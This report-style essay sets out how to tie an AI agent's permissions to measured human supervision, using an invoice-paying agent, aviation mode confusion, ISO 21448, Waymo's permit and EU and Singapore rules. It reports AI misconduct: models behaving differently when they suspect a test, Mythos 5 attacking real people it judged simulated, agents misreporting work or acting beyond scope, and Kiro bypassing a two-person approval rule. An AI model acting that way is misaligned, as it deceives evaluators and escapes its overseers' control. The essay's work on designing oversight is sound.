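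The crew were aiming for 137 knots, but by the time they tried to climb away, they were too slow and too low to do so. The speed fell to about 103 knots before the aircraft hit the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to add power before the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so in most circumstances, but not in HOLD mode. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It said the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in its documentation and training also contributed.

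The display showed HOLD throughout the last part of the approach. The crew could tell from this that the system was holding something, but not that nobody was now controlling the speed.

### Finding the traps in advance

Designers can search for such traps before anyone uses the system. In 2002, John Rushby published one method for doing this, and Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published another. Each method models the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and uses a simpler model of the same kind for what the operator believes. A program runs the two models through every possible sequence of events and reports any that leaves the machine in a different state from the one the operator expects. Rushby applied his method to an airliner's autopilot that could climb past the altitude its pilots had set.

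Degani and Heymann also looked for two subtler mismatches. A mode change may be available that the operator doesn't know about, or the operator may expect a mode change that the machine won't make.

The invoice agent's lease can serve as a small example. Leaving out the safe stop, the agent has three modes in working hours. In *Draft*, no batch of payments is open. In *Pay*, a batch is open and the lease is valid. In *Paused*, a batch is open but the lease has lapsed, so the agent only drafts. Each cell below gives the mode that follows an event:

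| Event | From Draft | From Pay | From Paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk opens a batch | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| The clerk checks the waiting invoices | Draft | Pay | Pay |
| Five minutes pass without a check | Draft | Paused | Paused |
| The agent releases the last payment | Cannot happen | Draft | Cannot happen |

The clerk thinks in only two modes, paying and drafting, because Draft and Paused look the same on an ordinary day. In the clerk's mind, opening a batch starts payments, five minutes without a check ends them, and checking an invoice never starts anything. The two models then run side by side:

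| Event | Agent's mode | What the clerk believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the afternoon | Draft | Drafting |
| The clerk opens a batch | Pay | Paying |
| A phone call lasts more than five minutes | Paused | Drafting |
| The clerk checks the waiting invoices | Pay | Drafting |

Three events are enough to produce a dangerous mismatch. The clerk sees the last check as tidying up after a batch that has ended, but the software renews the lease in response. Of the six combinations of mode and belief, four can occur, and this is the only dangerous one. If the clerk turns to other work, the agent will release a payment every two minutes until the short lease runs out again, so at most three payments could go out unchecked. The clerk may also dismiss the takeover request that follows, because it concerns payments they don't think the agent is making.

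The company could fix this by adding a "Resume payments" button and having a check alone leave the agent in Paused. With that change, the search finds no mismatch, even though the clerk still thinks in two modes. The company could instead train the clerk to tell Draft from Paused, but the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had also been trained.

The method is only as good as the company's guess about what people believe. This clerk knew that the lease had lapsed, but a clerk who missed the message would hold a different false belief. The company would have to repeat the search for each misunderstanding that staff report. The search is feasible because the modes are controlled by the gateway, which is ordinary software with a manageable number of states, and not by the language model, whose behaviour nobody could predict this way.

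### What drivers infer from names and icons

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem with far less training than pilots. In 2019, the IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes-Benz dashboard while the car's driver assistance was running. Half of them had first received a short introduction to the icons. In both groups, people often couldn't explain why the car had temporarily stopped keeping itself in the lane, even though they weren't driving and so had more attention to give the display than a driver would.

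The IIHS also surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe to do with five driver assistance systems, telling them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name, although all five systems needed constant supervision. The survey measured first impressions, and owners may learn their system's limits. But a clerk's deputy who covers for a sick colleague may know little about a mode beyond its name.

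### What coding agents' modes permit

The names of agents' modes can also mislead. In *AuthorityLens* (September 2026), Chen, Jing and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that an owner might want to control, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored credentials. For each outcome, they used the source code and experiments to find the smallest group of participants who could bring it about. A participant could be the agent, the user or a model acting as reviewer.

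| Mode | Outcomes within reach, out of 599 | Of these, outcomes that need the user |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 7 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 7 |

Gemini and OpenCode both have a mode called Plan, which suggests that the agent will think and not act. Gemini's Plan mode removes most of what the agent can do. OpenCode's restricts how the main agent edits files, but the agent can still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all without needing anyone else. Switching OpenCode from Build to Plan whenever the supervisor went home would therefore change nothing on this measure.

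The name "Full Access" is also misleading because it suggests that the agent can reach much more, when the mode adds only two outcomes. The mode removes the second participant, so the share of outcomes that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. Codex also has a mode in which a reviewing model takes the user's place, and it has the same totals as Ask for approval. A single label such as "access level" would hide the distinction between what an agent can do and who must agree to it.

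The counts show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, give a trivial outcome the same weight as a disastrous one, and apply only to the versions tested. A reviewer who approves everything also counts as a full participant, so approval fatigue would weaken the real separation. The main result still holds, which is that a company choosing modes has to test what each one permits.

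In an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues found that 73% of 115 software practitioners believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed. The 18 people interviewed were less sure, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey didn't test anyone's knowledge, so some of the 73% may be overconfident, as Sarter and Woods found pilots to be.

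The practitioners best understood what they could see. One found each permission request clear but lost track of the agent once the requests were turned off. Another refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. A third gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. That agent stayed within its permissions, but these covered more than the task its user had in mind.

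Similar surprises occur outside programming. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Students regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. They trusted it least with emailing a professor (3.10 out of 5), and strongly wanted it to ask first (4.65). Pochampally and colleagues compare the students' reactions to pilots' surprise when their automation did something correct but unexpected.

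### Rules for an agent's modes

A company that links permissions to supervision should keep the number of modes small. Sarter and Woods recommend this for cockpits, and found that pilots became proficient in only some of the modes available to them. No study gives a safe maximum. The advice also conflicts with dividing an operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own limits, because every region is a potential mode.

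The binding link makes this conflict easier to manage because weaker supervision can only remove permissions. If the company ranks its levels of supervision in a single order, each level's permissions include those of the level below. Ten kinds of action then give at most 11 distinct scopes, whereas switching each one independently would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The software can still track finer distinctions internally, but it should show two states to the clerk as one only if they permit the same actions and respond in the same way to anything the clerk does. Draft and Paused permitted the same actions but did not always respond to the clerk in the same way.

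A mode's name should describe what the agent may do. "Drafting only, no payments" is clumsier than "Plan" but leaves less to guess, and "Paying without approval" would warn people of a risk that isn't obvious from "Full Access". The IIHS survey and the AuthorityLens results both support this rule, though neither tested whether better names prevent mistakes.

Numbers need units for the same reason. After the Strasbourg crash, the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism recommended showing the selected descent on the main flight display and in unambiguous units. The invoice agent may release 50 payments a day, and the company tolerates an expected loss of €50 a day from them, so a "50" without a unit on the clerk's screen could mean either limit.

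The agent's scope should never widen silently. Software can narrow it automatically, but widening it should require a deliberate act that has no other purpose, like pressing the "Resume payments" button. Sarter and Woods describe a 1990 A320 crash at Bangalore that shows the danger of giving one action two meanings. Pilots could enter a particular descent mode in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude, but this changed the mode only when the aircraft was close to the previously selected altitude. The crew did not discover which mode they were in until ten seconds before impact.

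The argument for treating the two directions differently is that one mistake does more harm than the other. Some invoices go out late if the clerk thinks the agent is paying when it is only drafting, but nobody catches a forgery if the clerk thinks it is drafting when it is paying. Requiring consent for every change would prevent both errors, but it would also let the agent keep its wider permissions while it waited for an absent clerk to agree.

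Every change, in either direction, needs a signal that the clerk will notice. A new word on a screen isn't enough, because in Boeing research described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), pilots missed 30% to 40% of mode changes even when the display highlighted them. The simulator study showed that a disappearing symbol is an even weaker signal. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch for people whose eyes are busy, and displaying recent mode changes. More than half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and one interviewee wanted a fixed place that shows which permissions are active. The clerk's screen could include both the record and the active permissions, with one sound when payments start and a different one when they stop.

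Adding signals can also make people pay less attention to each one. The Strasbourg aircraft had no ground-proximity alarm, and the French commission considered whether one would have saved it. The alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, and an average crew needed about 13 seconds to react and level off. But the alarms available then also gave false warnings on that approach. The commission thought a crew used to false warnings would very probably have ignored the real one. It thought a crew would very probably have reacted if its airline had eliminated the false warnings and trained it to respond immediately. The commission called this speculation, but the same reasoning applies to the clerk. The software should use sounds only for changes in what the agent may do, not for every finished draft.

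Finally, the company has to check whether supervisors know what the agent may do. At irregular moments, it could hide the mode label on the screen and ask the clerk whether the agent can release a payment now, how large the payment could be, and what would change that. These questions correspond to the three difficulties of identifying a mode, understanding it and predicting what follows. The company should separately count the dangerous errors, in which the clerk says the agent may do less than it actually may.

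Sarter and Woods object to this kind of test because asking the question prompts people to think about its subject. When asked, a clerk who would never have wondered about the mode works it out. Sarter and Woods prefer to include an event that people will respond to only if they know the mode. For example, the company could put the agent into Pay during a rehearsal with fake invoices and see whether the clerk starts checking. The direct questions are still worth asking, because a clerk who gets them wrong even with the reminder doesn't know the mode.

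## Testing the arrangement and deciding when to widen or narrow it

Even if every part of the invoice company's arrangement worked as designed, the agent could still pay a forger. ISO 21448, a standard for car engineers, covers searching for this kind of failure before release and responding to cases that appear later.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the car industry's standard for SOTIF, which concerns harm from systems whose parts all work. For example, a working camera may not pick out a pale truck against a bright sky. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken cable or a programming error.

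The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A second camera guards against the first one breaking, but low sun will dazzle both. At the invoice company, if a malfunction makes the gateway crash and let a payment through, a second gateway could stop it. But if a forged invoice passes every check, a second gateway with the same checks would pass it too.

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a system may meet into four areas, according to whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the invoice agent, they might contain:

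| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An English invoice that matches its order | An email that asks for new bank details |
| Unknown | A new invoice layout that the agent reads correctly | A kind of forgery that nobody at the company has seen |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers shrink the known one by changing the design. They can shrink the unknown one only by finding what is in it, and they can never show that it is empty. The standard's process runs roughly as follows:

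1. Specify what the system should do, the domain in which it should do it and its known limits.
2. Identify the harm it could cause, and judge how severe that would be and whether a person could prevent it.
3. Look for weaknesses in the system and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour.
4. Change the design to remove or reduce the risk.
5. Test the changed system in the known hazardous situations.
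6. Look for unknown ones, for example through long trials in ordinary use.
7. Decide whether the evidence justifies release.
8. Monitor the system in the field, and go back to an earlier step when something new turns up.

At the fourth step, restricting the domain is as valid a fix as improving the system. The company can exclude Polish invoices instead of looking for a model that reads them well.

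The analysis has to include foreseeable misuse, so the invoice company has to design for a clerk who stops reading approval prompts.

The company should depart from the standard in one respect, by analysing forged invoices together with smudged ones. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, and few drivers encounter a road that someone has altered to deceive their car, but companies routinely receive forged invoices.

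### Weaknesses to look for

The third step needs a list of ways agents go wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, compiled one from 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, and sorted the 6,623 failures into 23 types.

In 7.5% of the failures, the agent acted on something outside the scope of its task. In 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Three other types of failure that matter for invoices were more common: ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (11.5%), and misreporting what it had done (10.3%). Only 1.2% of the failures were unnecessary requests for permission.

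The company can't use any of these percentages as an error rate in its formula, because they are shares of complaints. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, and people post about failures they notice and find worth describing. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures and asked which ones they had met. The resulting ranking was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

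In the same survey, participants expected the failures they rated as more serious, across the 23 types, to be harder to notice. They gave the highest severity score, 4.24 out of 5, to agents that bypass a security control. These are opinions about short written scenarios, but they are consistent with the earlier suspicion that a clerk's catch rate will be lowest where the losses are largest.

Applied to the invoice agent, the analysis might start like this:

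| Weakness | Triggering condition | Harm | Role of the supervisor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent expands its task | A reminder for one invoice mentions two others that the company disputes | The agent pays all three | The clerk assumes that somebody approved them | The gateway refuses any invoice marked as disputed |
| The agent doesn't ask | Two invoices look like duplicates | The company pays twice | Nobody alerts the clerk, who has to notice unprompted | The gateway holds a second payment against the same order |
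| The agent misreports its work | The bank's system fails to answer in time | An invoice shows as paid when it isn't | The clerk relies on the agent's summary | The screen shows the bank's record |
| The agent misreads a document | A scan has a smudged digit | The wrong account receives the money | The clerk can compare the payment with the original | The gateway compares the account with the supplier register |
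| The agent trusts forged text | An invoice quotes a real order for goods that never arrived | A fraudster collects up to €10,000 | The clerk can catch it only by asking the warehouse | The domain excludes orders without a delivery record |
| The clerk approves without reading (foreseeable misuse) | The end of the month brings 100 items to check | Any of the above | The supervisor's lapse is part of the cause | The software limits the clerk's checks, and the rest wait in draft |

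The remedies for disputed invoices, missing delivery records and excess checks narrow what the agent may do, and none relies on the clerk becoming more careful. The last row shows why the company should look at supervisor and agent together. A month-end rush makes the problem in every other row more dangerous, even though the agent itself gets no worse.

Few people have applied SOTIF to language models so far, and the closest work is about cars. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) used ISO 21448 and a newer document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, to assess Talk2Drive, open-source software in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They gave four models the same 30 commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer, which is too slow for steering. Feakins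 and colleagues judged the existing solutions incomplete under both documents.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may respond faster. The more lasting problem is that the carmaker, like the invoice company, has to vouch for a model that another company trained for general use, and it has no access to the training data.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey agents for power grids, vehicles, large computers and communication networks. They take from SOTIF (ISO 21448) the need to define a domain, detect when the system has left it and fall back safely. In all four fields they found inadequate human oversight and no standard way to evaluate whether an agent is trustworthy. Neither work takes an office agent through the whole process, so the company has no worked example to copy.

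### How many payments and planted errors are enough

The rule for releasing payments is based on estimates that at most 0.2% of the agent's payments are wrong and that the clerk catches at least 79% of the wrong ones. The company can test both estimates before relying on them.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *N* payments in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 gives the 3/*N* rule of thumb, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that *p* is no more than 0.002, the company needs 3/0.002 = 1,500 payments without an error. At 40 a day, that takes 37.5 working days.

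An agent that only just meets the standard will almost never pass this test. With an error rate of 0.002, it would make three errors in 1,500 payments on average. Even an agent with a quarter of that error rate would get through without a mistake only 47% of the time. The company can instead decide in advance to tolerate an error or two and run a longer trial:

| Wrong payments allowed | Payments needed | Working days at 40 a day |
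|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 37.5 |
| 1 | About 2,370 | 59 |
| 2 | About 3,150 | 79 |

Testing the clerk takes far fewer trials, because 79% is much less extreme than 0.2%. A clerk who catches exactly 79% of planted errors would catch 13 in a row with probability 0.79¹³, or slightly under 5%. Catching 13 out of 13 therefore supports a catch rate above 79%, while 12 out of 12 would not quite be enough.

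This test also fails many good supervisors. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a clerk whose true catch rate is 0.94, well above the requirement.

| Planted errors the clerk may miss | Planted errors needed | Chance that a 0.94 clerk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 45% |
| 1 | 21 | 64% |
| 2 | 28 | 77% |

Planted errors have to be rare. At one a week, the shortest test takes three months and the longest takes more than six. If the company wants separate catch rates for misread invoices and forgeries, it has to plant 13 of each.

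The company has to choose its test before testing starts. A manager who repeats the 13-error test until the clerk passes will eventually approve almost anyone. A clerk with a true catch rate of 0.79 has more than a 40% chance of passing at least once in 12 attempts.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what comes later. Making 1,500 payments to the same 30 suppliers is weak evidence about how the agent will handle a thirty-first. The company also has to know about every error. Suppliers take up to two weeks to notice missing money, so it should wait that long after the last payment before counting errors. A supplier who has received the same payment twice may never mention it, so somebody other than the clerk should also check a sample of payments against the bank's records.

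### Why a model update voids the results

If the vendor replaces the model with a new version on day 38, the company's record of 1,500 clean payments comes from an agent it no longer uses. The new version may be better on average and still make mistakes the old one never made, such as misreading European decimal commas.

The update also makes the clerk's test result unreliable, although the clerk hasn't changed. The company modelled its planted errors on the old agent's mistakes, and the clerk has learned where that agent tends to go wrong. If the new agent makes different mistakes, or explains them more persuasively, the old catch rate no longer applies. Changing the prompt or a tool can have the same effects. The company should ask its vendor for a version of the model that won't change, and treat the agent as new after any change until tests show otherwise.

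The organization doesn't have to wait another 37.5 days to test each new version of the agent. It can keep the 1,500 invoices from the first trial, along with the correct payment for each, and run the new version on all of them overnight with no connection to the bank. This replay tests how the agent handles known situations, but not how it would handle new forgeries or how well the clerk monitors it.

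Until the clerk has passed the test again, it is cautious to assume that the supervision catches no errors. The rule would then let the agent release eight payments a day, provided the replay supports the old error rate, and the clerk would release the rest. If the vendor brings out a new version every three months and the clerk's test takes three months, the company will never get past this limit, so it would do better to skip some versions.

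Tests of the gateway remain valid after a model update because they don't involve the model. The IT department can send forbidden requests straight to the gateway, which should reject a payment of €10,001 no matter who requests it.

### When the model suspects a test

Results from artificial tests are harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

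A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without this information, nobody can correct a test result for the effect.

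A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly improve its behavior, and that this effect can appear with a single update. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. peralice chose a single environment and calls the work tentative. If the result holds more widely, a company that ran the same obvious test on both versions could have got a roughly accurate picture of the older one and a far too flattering picture of the newer one.

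*AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises a 2025 experiment on OpenAI models in which the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During a British security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

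The invoice company should therefore count every failure in an artificial test against the agent and give less weight to the successes. Its best evidence will come from ordinary work. The agent can draft the first 1,500 payments for real invoices while the clerk releases each one. The model may still treat the work as a possible test, but there are no fake suppliers or implausible amounts to suggest that it is one. The replay is weaker in this respect because old dates may look suspicious. Planted errors avoid this problem if the software adds them after the agent has finished, because only the clerk sees them.

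### How California narrowed Waymo's permit

Regulators of driverless cars already have to decide when to change a system's scope. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove on stretches closed for construction, and began restoring them on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

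On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

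The DMV acted before anyone was hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo says the closure incident involved no collision or injury, and points to a record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A good average can be accurate and still provide little evidence about one known triggering condition. The invoice agent's 1,500 clean payments would be equally poor evidence about forged requests if none had arrived during the trial.

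The restriction was also narrow. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, where nothing has changed, and may still use freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the DMV restricted the permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Testing with a driver is therefore unaffected, so the same car may use the same road only under stronger supervision, as a binding link requires.

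Widening takes much longer in California than narrowing. The DMV imposed the restriction six days after the first incident, while the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) took from 28 January to 14 August to approve the updated safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and new vehicle. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that, under rules the state adopted in April, makers of light driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and submit a structured safety case. By the 3/*N* rule, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, so the decision to widen has to depend mostly on the safety case.

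Before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date. The earlier pause shows why evidence about the specific problem that caused a pause matters. Waymo had paused freeway driving once, worked on the problem and resumed, but its cars entered a closure again about 14 weeks after the first freeways reopened.

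### Conditions for changing the invoice agent's scope

The company should likewise let software or any member of staff narrow the agent's scope without proving anything, but require evidence and a named person's approval to widen it.

| Event | What the agent loses at once |
|---|---|
| The model, its prompt or a tool changes | All releases until the replay, then all but eight a day until the clerk passes again |
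| A wrong payment leaves the bank | Releases of that kind, until somebody finds the cause |
| The clerk misses a third planted error in the last 28 | Releases that rely on that clerk's supervision |
| The bank or a supplier warns of a fraud | Payments to the suppliers concerned |
| The gateway accepts a request that it should have refused | Everything except reading mail |

Some of these restrictions will prove unnecessary. A clerk with a true catch rate of 0.94 will miss at least three of 28 errors about 23% of the time. The company can accept that if it has a second clerk who has passed the test. The fourth row resembles a California rule. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, when officials declare an area off limits during a public safety incident, driverless cars may not enter it and any already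 inside must leave.

Widening should require all of the following:

- The agent has passed its payment trial with the current model, prompt and tools.
- The clerk has passed a test with planted errors in the past six months, at the workload that the wider scope would bring.
- The expected loss stays within €50 a day at the new scope, and no single loss can exceed €10,000.
- A rehearsal of the safe stop has worked with the new actions included.
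- Somebody who doesn't benefit from faster payments has approved the change, which covers one limit only and lapses after three months unless that person renews it.

Suppose the finance manager wants the agent to release 60 payments a day instead of 40. The expected loss without supervision rises from €240 to €360, so the clerk now has to catch 86% of wrong payments while checking 50% more of them in total. Under the fatigue curve Turan assumed, the clerk would catch an average of only 79% over 60 checks, leaving an expected loss of about €76 a day. Before allowing the increase, the company would have to bring in a second clerk and test both at the new workload. To support a catch rate of 86%, they would need to catch all 21 planted errors in the test.

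### Authority that grows unnoticed

These conditions apply only when somebody decides to widen the scope, but permissions can also grow without a decision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents involving agents. In one, Amazon's programming agent Kiro had the job of fixing a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which nobody had to decide to grant. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

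The incident collection also includes cases where supervision lapsed while the system was still working as expected. Reported incidents can't show how common this is, because an agent that has too much authority but does no harm goes unreported. But the mechanism is familiar from the allow rules of programming agents, many of which cover far more than the command that prompted them.

At the invoice company, an IT technician might lend the agent an administrator's login to fix a problem with the supplier register and forget to withdraw it. No test of payments would reveal this. A program should therefore, once a week, try every action on the forbidden list with every credential the agent holds and report any that succeed. Borrowed logins should also expire, like the agent's own credentials.

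### Does a good record earn more scope?

A serious objection to this scheme is that it widens the agent's scope just as the clerk's checking weakens. The months of correct payments that give the company evidence for trusting the agent also lead the clerk to conclude that checking is pointless, as happened in the experiments on complacency with reliable automation.

The delegation survey supports the same conclusion. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only read about it, and were more willing to keep delegating. They also tended to reword their instructions or check more by hand, while people who had only read about the failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. The experienced users may know that most failures are easy to repair, but they had mostly encountered visible ones, which is poor preparation for a less visible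 failure such as a forged invoice.

Complacency could raise losses even as the agent improves. Suppose the agent improves until only 0.1% of its payments are wrong, half the original estimate, and the clerk relaxes until the catch rate drops from 0.94 to 0.50. The expected loss without supervision halves to €120 a day, but the expected loss after the clerk's checks rises from about €14 to €60, which exceeds the company's limit.

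Worse, an inattentive clerk makes the agent's record look better. An agent with an error rate of 0.002 makes an average of three errors in 1,500 payments. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, and nobody else reports the rest, the log will show no errors about two-thirds of the time. The company would take that log as proof that it should give the agent more scope.

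The company can meet most of this objection by never using one record as a substitute for the other. The payment trial is evidence about the agent only if someone other than the clerk looks for errors, and the planted errors are evidence only about the clerk's recent performance. A year without errors by the agent should therefore not change the catch rate in the formula. Because complacency takes time to develop, the company should also test the clerk again two or three months after it widens the agent's scope, and let the wider scope lapse if the clerk does worse.

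The clerk may still relax, but this limits how long the agent then keeps permissions that depend on the clerk's attention. The hardest period comes when the agent is reliable enough that the clerk stops expecting errors, but has not yet completed the 7,200 clean payments that would justify releasing 40 a day with nobody watching. At 40 payments a day, that period lasts for months. During it, the company should use a good record to make the clerk's work easier before using it to widen the agent's scope.

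## Comparing the arrangement with laws and published frameworks

An auditor or insurer judging the invoice agent can compare it with one law and three voluntary documents that bear most directly on how an agent's permissions relate to its oversight. None of them requires software to narrow an agent's permissions when measured monitoring weakens, as the company's software does. The UN rules for driver assistance go further by prohibiting a car from leaving its lane when it can't detect where its driver is looking.

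### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law is the EU's AI Act. Its official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
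- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

Under *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer in the Act, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even in normal use, it must suspend the system and inform the authorities.

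This requires proportionate oversight but doesn't make the system's permitted actions depend on it, so a deployer that provides too little breaks the law, but the system can keep running. The duty to suspend comes closer to creating that dependence, but it stops the whole system instead of only its riskiest actions, and it relies on somebody noticing the risk.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the EU's standards bodies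 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The invoice agent will probably never come under Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes an accounting agent that checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payments, and classes it as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applications, however, is high-risk. Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a forger who takes €10,000 from a company threatens none of these. The auditor can still use Article 14 as a benchmark.

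### Oversight of the system or of each action

It is debatable whether Article 14 sets one level of oversight for the whole system or a level for each action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the stricter, per-action view. Before each action, software would work out the necessary oversight from the fixed properties of that kind of action and from live data. For instance, if an agent calls a credit-scoring model and an applicant's score is close to the cut-off, the case would go to a person because an error is more likely.

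The deployer would also need a record of each step: the proposed action, the assessment of its risk, whom the software notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened. Without such records, according to the paper, a provider can show only that it designed oversight, not that anyone exercised it. To prevent bottlenecks, the software would hold back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The invoice agent could keep drafting while one payment waited.

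This is a sensible design for an agent whose risk changes from step to step, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which refers to the risks of the *system* and requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. By the paper's own account, the article doesn't always require approval in advance, because the need for it depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. Even the strict reading only matches the reviewer to the action. It doesn't remove the agent's permission to take that action when the reviewer is tired.

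*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) moves human work to an earlier stage. People would set the agent's limits, let it run, inspect the results and revise the limits, which according to the paper is compatible with Article 14. That would suit the invoice company, whose agent releases payments within limits without prior approval. But Article 14 also requires effective oversight during use, so the company would still need someone who can stop the agent. The paper does not settle who would be responsible for setting the limits, but suggests the duty could fall on the deployer under Article 26.

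### Two documents from Singapore

IMDA's framework of January 2026 is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they define when an agent needs human approval, particularly before irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. It also advises denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable, which is the closest any of the four texts comes to making an agent's permitted actions depend on its monitoring. This protects the company after the clerk has gone home, but not from a clerk who is at the desk and approves everything.

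The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight as the last of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It would match human decisions to an action's risk and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

That last step is risky unless someone measures the reviewer's accuracy separately, because a reviewer who misses errors makes the agent's record look cleaner. If permissions must match the strength of monitoring, the agent instead gets fewer permissions when its reviewer is weak.

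### The World Economic Forum's profile

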